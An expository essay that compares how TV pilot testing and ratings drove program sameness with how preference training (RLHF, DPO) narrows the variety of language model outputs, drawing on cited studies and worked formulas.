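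Hunter, Chinta and colleagues (2016), in *Moneyball for TV*, looked for predictors of audience size that a network could know before it filmed a pilot. They studied 107 dramas that started on the main networks in the 2010–2014 seasons. Their strongest predictor was a measure of the pilot script's complexity. To calculate it, they traced each part of the script's compound words, such as "gunshot", to its oldest known root, linked the roots that appeared together in a compound, and counted the links in the largest connected group. Together with the creators' past successes and whether the show was an adaptation, this measure explained about 21% of the variation in audience size over the first five episodes.

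The early episodes of adaptations drew about 22% fewer viewers than those of original concepts, although Hunter and colleagues had expected adaptations to draw more. *Predicting Nielsen Ratings from Pilot Episode Scripts* (Hunter, 2019) also found an advantage for original concepts among 183 network dramas, but the two samples overlap. Among 198 cable and streaming dramas, adaptations did better. *Predicting the Success of New Cable Series from Their Pilot Episode Scripts* (Hunter and Breen, 2017) reports that 55% of original series ended within two seasons, compared with 38% of adaptations.

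In these studies, "original" means only that a show wasn't based on an earlier work. An ordinary police drama invented by its writers counts as original, while a very strange show based on a comic book does not. The results therefore can't show whether networks are wrong to turn down unusual shows.

Hunter and Breen's conclusion that hits are "anything but flukes" goes too far. They had predicted that original cable shows would outperform adaptations. After finding the opposite, they counted adaptation as an advantage and reported how well shows with several advantages had done.

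Hunter and colleagues give a fairer test of the model using a show that was not in its data, Fox's *Minority Report* (2015). It was an adaptation with a simple script by a writer who had never created a series. The model correctly predicted a small audience, but its forecast average of 4.3 million viewers for the first five episodes was almost double the real figure of about 2.3 million. Like the pilot tests, the model may be more useful for spotting failures. Of 26 network dramas with none of the three advantages, 22 (85%) never got a second season, compared with a normal first-year failure rate of more than 60% for new shows.

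### Famous exceptions and famous rescues

The best-known failure of pilot testing is the test of *Seinfeld*. In 1989 NBC's researchers rated the pilot "weak". Most NBC pilots got that rating, but one executive told TV Guide that this one was "a weak weak". Viewers liked Jerry Seinfeld's stand-up routines but not the scenes with his friends, and some, especially older viewers, found the jumps between the two disorienting. In TelevisionWeek, an NBC executive quotes one viewer who couldn't get excited about a trip to the laundromat. NBC left the show off its autumn schedule.

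*Seinfeld* later became one of the most successful series in television history, but it had changed by then. Wurtzel calls the story an "urban myth" because the pilot had almost nothing in common with the show NBC went on to broadcast. *TV Pilot Testing* (Benoit, 2020), written for a company that sells pilot tests, even credits the test with the addition of Elaine, the female lead. According to NBC's report, viewers felt that Jerry needed a better supporting cast, which gives the claim some support but doesn't establish that the test led to Elaine.

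ABC turned down *All in the Family* after a test audience reacted badly, but it became a hit on CBS. Viewers who enjoyed it may have been ashamed to admit it because the characters voiced socially unacceptable opinions, according to EBSCO's *All in the Family Confronts Controversial Issues (TV)*. CBS also had different aims, as its new president wanted younger and wealthier viewers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). ASI's chief executive says the producers also changed the show, taking some of the advice from the testing and making the central marriage warmer.

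Researchers also have success stories. *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman* was the highest-testing pilot at CBS, though executives and advertisers didn't want it. The research chief, David Poltrack, told the head of the company that if the show failed, he could scrap the testing system and save millions. The show succeeded immediately. But CBS had held it back until midseason, which gave researchers time to test every episode and producers time to make many changes. Its success may owe as much to those changes as to the pilot's appeal.

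Goetz claims that *Fatal Attraction* would have made $50 million to $75 million with its old ending, instead of hundreds of millions. This is a guess, since the version with the old ending never had a general release in American theaters. Test audiences almost certainly preferred the new ending, because the score rose by 25 points. With 350 viewers at each screening and scores near 70%, chance differences between two audiences would seldom exceed 7 points. But this preference doesn't show how many tickets the old version would have sold. A studio could measure an ending's effect on sales by releasing two versions in different cities.

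A collection of such cases would not settle the matter either, because people are more likely to retell the story of a pilot that tested poorly and became a huge hit than of one that tested poorly and failed. Salem (2011), in *Inside the War Room*, notes that every producer of a show that tests horribly claims it is the next *Seinfeld*. To judge the tests, a researcher would need to count all the successes and failures at each score level.

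Even that count could mislead, because producers can use a poor test to improve a show, which makes the test's score look wrong. Viewers of the *Hill Street Blues* pilot said they wouldn't watch the series, but they liked some of the characters, and the producers made significant changes before the premiere. Brooks asks whether the "poor" test was a failure if those changes helped make the show a hit. The outcome also depended on later decisions, since NBC might have canceled the series if it hadn't won several Emmys, according to The Sternberg Report (2025).

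In March 2004 Jordan Levin, then co-chief executive of The WB, said the network would no longer use pilot tests in scheduling because too many shows had tested well and failed, or tested badly and succeeded. He wanted to "filter the noise out". The other five broadcast networks kept testing. By May 2005 Levin had left, and The WB had hired an outside company to test its pilots again. The WB's return to testing is weak evidence that the tests work, because it followed a change of management and a single season contains only a few new shows.

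### Finding a fault or ranking by approval

Test screenings reliably show filmmakers when an audience can't follow the plot, because viewers are the best judges of whether they understood it. Diagnosing this problem doesn't require a large sample. August (2006), in *Test screening The Movie*, describes showing an unfinished film to thirty friends and colleagues, who found it funny and dramatic enough but not entirely comprehensible. A filmmaker can fix a problem like this and check the new version with a new audience.

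Approval scores must predict much more when they are used to rank works. A network that picks the higher-scoring pilot assumes that the show will also attract more viewers week after week, against competing programs. That outcome depends partly on what other people choose, as the Music Lab experiment showed with songs. Averages also hide disagreement. *Home Improvement* scored average overall because some groups of men liked it very much and some groups of women strongly disliked it. Jeff Bader of ABC argued that strong dislike does no harm if other viewers are enthusiastic. Preston Beckman of Fox said that very unusual shows generally test badly, so a network that always chose the top scorer would favor familiar ones.

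The evidence favors using tests for diagnosis and rankings mainly for rejecting the worst pilots. Brooks recommends examining a show's separate elements instead of a single score, and Bader says tests can't predict success but can help with direction. Both worked in the industry, and neither offers a controlled comparison. Still, a diagnosis is a smaller claim than a forecast, and researchers can check it with a second test.

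In practice the two uses overlap. Test viewers of *Mad About You* liked its newlywed couple but disliked the final scene, in which they have sex on the kitchen counter while their family is in the next room. NBC could fix that easily, and the show ran for seven seasons after a below-average test. But those viewers had understood the scene, just as the audiences who rejected the first ending of *Fatal Attraction* had understood that ending. Changing what viewers disliked made the work more popular with them, which is an improvement only if the goal is approval.

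Audience scores are least useful when they come without reasons. According to Time, the actress Chris Noel lost her part in a CBS comedy in the 1960s because the line on the graph fell whenever she appeared, and nobody could explain why. Brooks advises researchers to ask viewers why they turned the dial. The comparisons used to train a reward model don't include the rater's reasons, so an answer that lost because it confused the rater is recorded the same way as one that was merely too blunt.

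## Whether ratings made television and popular music more alike

Researchers use pilot tests to predict a show's audience before it airs, and ratings to estimate that audience afterwards. A rating is the estimated share of households or people tuned to a program. It measures viewing, so a program that people love can get the same rating as one they leave on while cooking. Commercial broadcasters sell advertisers access to their viewers, so a higher rating usually means more money. Networks also use the ratings of current shows to help decide what to order next.

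Critics have long complained that relying on ratings makes television programs alike. Economists have shown that channels can end up copying one another even if they know exactly how many people will watch each program.

### Why rival channels show the same thing

Peter Steiner, an economist writing about radio, published the best-known model in 1952. Wildman and Owen explain its assumptions in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*. Every program belongs to a type, such as drama or news. Viewers care only about the type, so channels that show the same type split its audience. Advertisers pay according to the number of viewers.

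Suppose that 850 people want drama and 150 want news, and that neither group will watch the other type. Channels start up one at a time, and each picks the type that will bring it more viewers:

| Channels already showing drama | Viewers if the next one shows drama | Viewers if it shows news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 150 |
| 1 | 425 | 150 |
| 2 | 283 | 150 |
| 3 | 213 | 150 |
| 4 | 170 | 150 |
| 5 | 142 | 150 |

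The first five channels all choose drama and get 170 viewers each. The sixth is the first that would attract more viewers with news than with drama. Until it arrives, the 150 people who want news have nothing to watch, and four of the five drama channels add nobody to the total audience.

This happens because tastes in the example are lopsided. If 600 people wanted drama and 400 wanted news, the second channel would already choose news. Adding channels also brings programming closer to what viewers want. In the original example, a second news channel appears when the total reaches 13. The other 11 channels, or 85%, show drama, which matches the share of viewers who want it.

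What gets shown also depends on who owns the channels. A company that owned the only two channels would get 850 viewers by showing drama on both, but 1,000 by showing drama on one and news on the other. It would therefore serve both groups, whereas two rival owners would both show drama. Steiner concluded that a broadcasting monopoly funded by advertising might work better than competition.

Neither arrangement helps if the smaller audience can't cover the cost of a program. If a program needed 160 viewers to pay for itself, five drama channels would survive and nobody would make the news program, however much those 150 people wanted it. A later model by Spence and Owen doesn't assume that programs fall into fixed types, but Wildman and Owen report that it still predicts advertising-funded channels will crowd together where most viewers are. These channels will neglect expensive programs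 and those with small or unusually devoted audiences. Subscriptions reduce the problem because people who care more about a program can pay more for it.

### Programs that everyone will tolerate

Steiner's argument for monopoly fails if viewers will accept a second choice. *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) presented counterexamples to it. Wildman and Owen explain that the problem arises when a program is nobody's favorite but everyone would watch it if nothing else were on.

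If the example also includes a quiz show of this kind, the company with two channels can air it on one, reach all 1,000 people and leave the other channel empty. It pays for one program instead of two, but no viewer gets their first choice.

Two rival channels, unlike the monopolist, would both end up showing drama. If both showed the quiz, each would have 500 viewers, but either could get 850 by switching to drama. The other would then switch too, because half of 850 is more than the 150 viewers it would have left. The drama audience would get its favorite, leaving nothing for the news audience. With enough rival channels, both groups would get their favorites, while the monopolist would still have no reason to offer anything except the quiz.

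Paul Klein, who worked in audience measurement at NBC in the 1960s, thought that most viewing consisted of second choices. According to his theory of the "least objectionable program", people first decide to watch television and then settle on whatever bothers them least. A network should therefore try to offend as few viewers as possible, which favors familiar shows.

The theory assumes that about the same number of people watch whatever is on, and that they seldom switch off in disgust. It also works best when viewers have few alternatives. An inoffensive program can do well against two others like it, but with a hundred channels it will keep losing viewers to programs they actually like. Jeff Bader's argument that strong dislike does no harm if other viewers are enthusiastic makes more sense when there are that many channels.

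### American schedules from 1966 to 2002

Both theories suggest that American television should have offered little variety while three networks dominated it. Einstein (2002) tested this in *Program Diversity and the Program Selection Process on Broadcast Network Television*, a study for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. Einstein sorted every quarter-hour of the regular evening schedules of ABC, CBS and NBC into 22 types of program, covering the seasons that began in 1966–1974 and 1989–2002.

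The main index is 100 minus the percentage of time that the three most common types took up. If three types filled the whole schedule, it would be 0. If all 22 had equal time, it would be 86. The table gives the index for selected seasons, with the 1966 and 2002 values worked out from the study's program counts:

| Season beginning | Index | Three most common types |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 43 | Action, situation comedy, westerns |
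| 1969 | 50 | Films, situation comedy, musical variety |
| 1973 | 31 | Crime, films, situation comedy |
| 1989 | 39 | Situation comedy, crime, general drama |
| 1997 | 30 | Situation comedy, crime, newsmagazines |
| 2001 | 49 | General drama, situation comedy, crime |
| 2002 | 46 | Crime, general drama, situation comedy |

Variety rose and fell considerably between 1966 and 2002, but Einstein concludes that it was "not significantly different" at the end from what it had been at the start. A second index, which covers all 22 types, showed the same pattern. So did a new set of categories designed for the programs of the 1990s, with the low point again in 1997.

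The index never rose above 50, but that is weak evidence that the networks offered too little variety. A score of 86 would require as much time for country music shows as for comedies, and few viewers would want that. The index also can't detect changes within a type. Two crime dramas count as the same however much they differ, and a schedule full of imitations of one hit comedy scores the same as one full of original comedies. The study therefore tests whether networks filled their evenings with a few types of program, which is only part of what critics mean by sameness.

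Einstein also counted how many program types a viewer could choose from at any one time. With three networks, the average could range from 1, if they always showed the same type, to 3. It stayed at about 2.6 or higher until 1974 and was lowest in 1997, at 2.14. So the networks never came close to the example above, in which the first three channels all show drama.

Some variety would occur by chance. If each network had picked its programs at random from the 1973 mix, viewers would have had about 2.5 types to choose from. The actual figure was slightly higher, which suggests that the networks tried to avoid showing the same type at the same time. Random picks from the 1997 mix would also have given about 2.5 types, but the actual figure was 2.14. The networks therefore overlapped more in 1997 than chance would predict, although Einstein says they scheduled different types against each other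 in both periods. The overlap may partly reflect a habit of showing comedies early in the evening and dramas later.

### What more channels and fewer owners did

By 1997 most viewers had many channels besides the networks. Einstein suggests that music and variety shows left the networks partly because cable channels such as MTV and Comedy Central offered them all day. The networks then concentrated on comedies and dramas. The three networks could therefore become less varied, both individually and together, while viewers' total choice grew.

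The FCC had counted several hundred national cable networks by 2010, but they did not provide a channel for every taste, and advertisers still favored large audiences. In *Basic cable network segmentation toward minorities and other niche audiences*, Ji, Lin and Waterman (2013) studied 78 of the cable networks that sold advertising and generally found that those with larger audiences could charge more per thousand viewers. In 2011–12, the major broadcast networks charged an average of $19.48 per thousand viewers in the evening, compared with $10.61 for cable. At those prices, a cable network needed about 1.8 times as many viewers as a broadcast network to earn the same amount.

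Ji and colleagues found no evidence that advertisers paid less for Black or Hispanic viewers. They attribute the apparent shortage of programs for these audiences to the incentive to spend more on shows with broad appeal. Steiner's model predicts something similar for small audiences when programs are expensive.

New channels can also hurt the old ones, because a broadcaster that loses part of a program's audience to cable has less money to spend on that program. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* models broadcasters that choose both the type and the quality of their programs, and finds that program quality may be lower in a market with more competitors. More variety therefore does not always benefit viewers.

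Radio provides a more direct test of Steiner's claim about ownership. A 1996 law allowed many American radio stations to merge. Berry and Waldfogel (2001) and Sweeting (2010), both reviewed in George and Oberholzer-Gee's *Diversity in Local Television News* (2011), found that the mergers increased the variety of stations and music within local markets. This fits Steiner's claim, since a company that owns two stations gains little when one takes listeners from the other.

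The two studies had different results on whether listeners benefited. Berry and Waldfogel did not find that people listened more when they had a wider choice of station formats, such as country or news. Sweeting found that people did listen more when stations played a greater variety of songs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a new format label may be a poor guide to what a station plays.

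The effect doesn't appear everywhere. George and Oberholzer-Gee counted keywords in 296,633 transcripts of local television news and found that the number of stations and owners in a city had little consistent effect on how much the stations' topics differed. News may offer less room for difference, since nearly every station covered all 18 of the study's broad topics. Keyword counts also can't show whether two stations reported the same story differently.

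### Fifty years of hit songs

Charts show record labels what is popular, as ratings do for networks, so labels could also copy it. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, looked for signs that songs had become more alike. They used 30-second clips of 17,094 songs, 86% of those that reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010.

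Their software identified the chord changes and tone colors in each clip and sorted them into 16 common patterns, such as "guitar, loud, energetic". They then measured how varied the patterns were each year and how much that year's songs differed from one another. Both measures fell to a low around 1986, then peaked in the early 2000s.

The decline in variety came from tone color, not harmony. Loud guitars and aggressive drums took over much of the chart during the years of new wave, disco and hard rock. Variety recovered as those styles faded and rap spread. Mauch and colleagues found no evidence of a continuing loss of variety, though a researcher whose data ended in 1986 could reasonably have reported one.

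Joan Serrà and colleagues reported in 2012 that popular music had narrowed, but their study and the one by Mauch and colleagues measured different things. According to Mauch and colleagues, earlier research on recordings focused on technical properties such as loudness and the complexity of sound sequences, while they looked for features that a listener would recognize as musical. Both findings could be right, because the chart becomes more varied when rap joins rock on it, even if rock songs are becoming more alike.

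Melodies have become simpler. Hamilton and Pearce (2024), in *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, studied hand-made transcriptions of the main melodies from the top five American songs of each year since 1950. They found two major breaks, around 1975 and 2000. After each break, it became easier to predict the next note and its timing from the earlier ones. Steps between notes also became slightly smaller, but singers fitted in more notes:

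| Period | Average step between notes (semitones) | Notes per second | Notes per bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1975–1999 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2000–2022 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Hamilton and Pearce's study is good evidence that the melodies of the biggest hits became simpler, but weaker evidence that they became more alike. The study tracked yearly averages, and measuring homogenization would require comparing the melodies within each year, because five simple tunes can still be quite different. Five songs a year are also a very small part of popular music, and a style can spread for years lower in the chart before it reaches the top five.

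Other researchers have counted how many different songs succeed. *Who remembers the Beatles?* reports that an average of about 11 songs a year reached number one from the 1960s to the 1990s, compared with about seven a year from then until 2015. Interiano and colleagues describe a study by Ordanini and Nunes in which the number of songs in the American top 100 fell from 1974 until about 2003, then rose after legal download stores opened. The number of artists rose and then fell over the same period. These counts show how quickly hits replace one another, but not how musically varied they are.

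### How much of this the ratings caused

The television networks relied on ratings throughout the years Einstein studied, so ratings alone can't explain why the index fell from 50 to 31 in four years, or why it rose from 30 to 49 between 1997 and 2001.

Regulation is one possible explanation for the changes in television's variety. From 1970 until the early 1990s, the FCC's financial interest and syndication rules stopped the three networks from producing most of their own evening programs and from profiting when other stations bought the reruns. The FCC hoped that independent producers would supply more varied shows. Variety fell soon after the rules took effect, reached its lowest point in 1997, two years after the FCC repealed the last of them, and then recovered. In 1971, another rule cut the networks' evening hours from about 75 a week to 63. The networks dropped less profitable programs,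 and films rose from 18% of the schedule to 26% in one year.

Costs changed too. Einstein reports that an hour-long newsmagazine cost about $400,000 to make, compared with $2 million to $3 million for an hour of drama. Situation comedies sold especially well as reruns, so networks had more reason to produce them once they could share in the sales. Two networks could therefore choose the same type of program to save money or earn more from reruns, even if the ratings of different types had not changed.

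Producers blamed the networks' growing ownership of programs for making shows more alike. *Controlling Prime-Time* (Bielby and Bielby, 2003) quotes one who feared that with executives in control "every show begins to look alike". Research on music gives the argument some support. Peterson and Berger found that between 1948 and 1973 recordings were more alike when a few companies dominated the industry than when it was competitive. Later researchers added that large labels can avoid this by giving their divisions considerable independence.

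The television figures don't fit the producers' prediction. The three networks produced 14% of their evening schedules in 1990 and 66% in 2001, when the variety index was close to its highest level. Mauch and colleagues also found little sign of the cycles that Peterson and Berger described, although they studied a later period and measured sound directly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of ownership, because other things changed too. Cable television expanded in the same years that the networks began producing more of their own shows, and new equipment changed how hits sounded, such as the drum machines that spread during the 1980s, when percussive sounds were coming to dominate the charts.

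The radio mergers offer the best evidence that counting audiences leads to duplication. Stations sold advertisers access to their listeners both before and after the mergers, but a merged company no longer profited by drawing listeners from one of its stations to another, and variety increased. This suggests that competition for the same measured audience had been making stations more alike. The mergers don't show how varied radio would have been if nobody had counted listeners, because advertising gave every station a reason to seek a large audience anyway.

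For music, the connection to measurement is weaker still. Charts may encourage imitation, and Interiano and colleagues found that other songs followed changes in the hits in some respects, but that hits reflected the music of the past in others. The simpler melodies could be a response to sales figures, but they could equally come from the spread of hip-hop or new ways of making records. Testing the effect of charts would require comparing similar markets with and without chart information, as the Music Lab experiment did for downloads, but letting musicians write new songs in response.

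### When imitation stops paying

Copying a hit becomes less profitable as more people do it. In the six-channel example, one channel switches to news because a whole small audience is worth more than a sixth of a large one, not because its managers want to serve a minority.

American networks had a similar experience with game shows. *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* was so successful in the summer of 2000 that ABC scheduled it four times a week, and the network went from last place in the ratings to first. Rival networks rushed out their own game shows, but only NBC's *The Weakest Link* came close to matching *Millionaire*'s success. Game shows took up 6% of the three networks' evening schedules in each of the next two seasons, and had disappeared from them by the fall of 2002. Situation comedies declined more slowly, from 30% of the schedule in 1997 to 16% in 2001.

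People often attribute such reversals to audience fatigue, in which viewers tire of a type of program they have seen too much of. Crowding alone could have the same effect, since forty comedies may each do badly because they split an audience that is as large as ever. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the total audience for comedies had shrunk. Einstein offers a simpler economic explanation, that it makes no sense for networks to overproduce one type of program.

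If fatigue does occur, it strengthens the effect of competition. Suppose five channels are showing drama to 850 people, and slightly more than 100 of them get bored and stop watching. Each channel now has fewer than 150 viewers, so one of them would do better by switching to news, even though no sixth channel has started.

Songs that stand out also seem to have an advantage. Askin and Mauskapf found that songs too similar to others have more trouble climbing the Hot 100. Interiano and colleagues, summarizing their work, add that an especially unusual song could benefit from having few close rivals. But the data include only songs that reached the Hot 100, and the same originality might have made it harder for other musicians to get a record contract or airplay in the first place.

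The evidence that music goes through regular cycles of boredom and renewal is weak. *Who remembers the Beatles?* notes that the number of number-one songs peaked in almost every decade and suggests that each decade's sound may have "played out". The chart's recovery after 1986 also fits this idea, but one recovery can't establish a cycle.

This kind of correction happens only if audiences react to how much of something they have already had and producers learn of the reaction. An ordinary reward model, however, scores each answer without regard to how many similar ones the language model has already given, so a popular style can keep earning high scores until developers collect new ratings or change the reward.

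## Why preference-trained models give similar answers

An ordinary reward model doesn't penalize repetition, so a language model can earn the highest average score by giving raters' favorite answer every time. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model's output nearly uniform.

### How a small majority becomes a near certainty

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives the two equally often. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between their rewards is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The ideal trained model weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(reward/β), so the odds of A over B become

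exp(0.41/β) = (60/40)^(1/β)

With β at 1 the model matches the raters and gives A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this rule and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal model gives A:

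| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The reward gap of 0.41 in this example describes the raters exactly, so the uniformity comes from the objective and not from an error in the reward model. Switching from an even mix of answers to A alone raises the average reward by 0.20. It also moves the model a KL divergence of 0.69 from its starting point. The penalty for that move is 0.07 when β is 0.1 and 0.69 when β is 1, so the switch is worthwhile only at the smaller β. Hu, Kong and colleagues point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) that the solution holds for any reward, including the true one. As β approaches zero, the ideal model gives only the most preferred answer.

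Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. DPO is designed to reach the same solution as training with a reward model, so the same arithmetic applies.

The starting model still affects the result. If it gave A 1% of the time and B 99%, training with β at 0.1 would raise A's share only to 37%, even though most raters prefer A.

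Exaggerating the majority preference can be useful when the minority is simply mistaken. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this may be random error. If six raters in ten choose the correct answer and the others make a mistake, a model should always give the correct answer. But if the split reflects taste or politics, the same training nearly eliminates an answer that 40% of people prefer.

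Slocum and colleagues also suggest that the ideal model would almost always pick one of two synonyms that people like about equally. Their formula supports this only at the bottom of the usual range for β. When β is 0.1, a 51/49 split in raters' preferences becomes a 60/40 split in the model's choices. Answers that raters like exactly equally keep their starting proportions.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

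Raters can still favor the more conventional answer in ties like these. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text even when the alternatives are equally correct. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe statements that are easy to process.

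The researchers measured a text's familiarity by the probability that a language model assigned to it before any instruction or preference training. Such a model assigns a high probability to conventional text. They then formed 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores.

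Raters tended to find the more familiar answer in a pair more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that an answer one standard deviation more familiar than the other was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than an answer one standard deviation less familiar, depending on which model's probabilities were used to measure familiarity.

This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. In another check on four datasets, models without preference training gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. The researchers did not match those pairs for correctness, and in one dataset an AI model had chosen the preferred answers. Television executives similarly said that very unusual pilots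 test badly.

Zhang and colleagues add the bias to the reward as α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability. The ideal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was twice as common as another becomes four times as common. With the researchers' lower estimate of α, 0.57, and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, and a lead of 2 to 1 would become about 100 to 1. However, the researchers measured α on the average probability per word fragment, so the 100 to 1 figure is a guide only for very short answers.

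### Where in training the variety disappears

Kirk and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early evidence that RLHF narrows a model's output. They found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that the same study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

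Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later looked for the training stage responsible for the loss of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The Think branch reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct branch answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. A third branch, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning.

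The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from programming to storytelling. Software turned the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers, and they measured the average distance between the lists. The table shows changes as a percentage of the starting model's variety:

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
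| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Imitation caused the largest loss of variety in both of the first two branches, and in Think it left little for the preference stage to remove. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training examples, since Think imitated about 2.3 million answers from only two other AI models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the variety that Think had lost. An AI judge also supplied some of Instruct's preference data, so the 23% does not measure the influence of human raters alone.

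*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from preference training. The researchers tested Tülu 3, another open family, just before and just after DPO. The models chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about common misconceptions. After DPO, the correlation between the errors of separate runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

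Shared errors make a crowd less useful. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. By this formula, ten copies of the larger model were worth 1.9 independent forecasters before DPO and 1.3 afterwards. Begin and colleagues also ran a simulated betting market with ten copies of a finished Llama model. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy managed alone. Yet DPO also raised the larger Tülu model's own accuracy from 68% to 78%. Each copy became a better forecaster, while adding more copies helped less.

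Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied the same Tülu models and Olmo 3 in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* and reached a different conclusion. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. For most requests, the average similarity of a model's answers was already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO raised it only modestly.

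The two teams may disagree because they measured different things. Two essays on the same subject get a high similarity score even if they reach opposite conclusions, so the score may barely change when a model's conclusions do. Begin and colleagues looked only at which option a model chose.

Fortier and colleagues suspect that models learn their most common answers even earlier, from ordinary text. They trained a Llama model that had never learned to follow instructions on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test topics. The model still favored one image for most of those topics. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and called time a river in 48% of its answers. But adding one example with an image the model already favored raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

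These results fit the formulas above, in which training amplifies what the starting model already tends to produce, but they don't rule out a separate contribution from preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After that training, all of a model's answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. How much each stage contributes seems to depend on the model family and its training data.

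### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, and that loss is desirable. To separate it from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one programming test, where most of the lost variety had consisted of errors.

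No such check exists for stories. By one measure, the starting model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to about seven distinct stories, while the trained models' stories amounted to between two and three. The trained models used a wider vocabulary, but their stories were closer to one another in meaning. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time.

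Shypula and colleagues found in 2025 that preference-tuned models can offer more variety than their starting models when only good answers are counted. Suppose a starting model gives 16 answers, of which four are usable and all different, while the trained model gives 15 usable answers of six kinds. The trained model repeats itself more, but it gives a user six distinct usable options instead of four. Karouzos and colleagues did not see this in school mathematics, where the starting model's correct answers amounted to 1.7 distinct kinds and the trained models' to between 1.3 and 1.6, even though the trained models had almost twice as many correct answers.

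*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose at random from equally likely options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. Better quality can't explain this loss of variety, because the options were equally good.

### Similar answers from different models

Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

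*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence still needs explaining.

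The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave this request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes the models look more alike than they usually are.

Neither team collected human answers to the same requests. *The One-Word Census*, a 2026 study of 105 models, cites work by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creativity tests and found that the models' answers were far more alike.

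Similarity between finished models doesn't show that preference training caused it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained them on overlapping data or on text written by other models. Rival television channels duplicated one another because each wanted the largest audience, but language models could become alike by learning from the same material.

### Restoring variety and what it costs

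Raising β would make a model's answers more varied, but it would also keep the model close to its starting behavior, so it would learn less from raters. Slocum and colleagues avoid this by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The other charges it for answers that the starting model considered unlikely. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the weight β. If the first part has its own weight, η, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

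(starting probability)^(β/η) × exp(reward/η)

In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, doubling η to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%, and setting η to 1 returns it to 60%.

The formula also suggests why this can lower quality. With η at 1 and β at 0.1, an answer that was originally a million times less likely than another with the same reward becomes only about four times less likely. Strange text that the reward model fails to penalize could then appear much more often.

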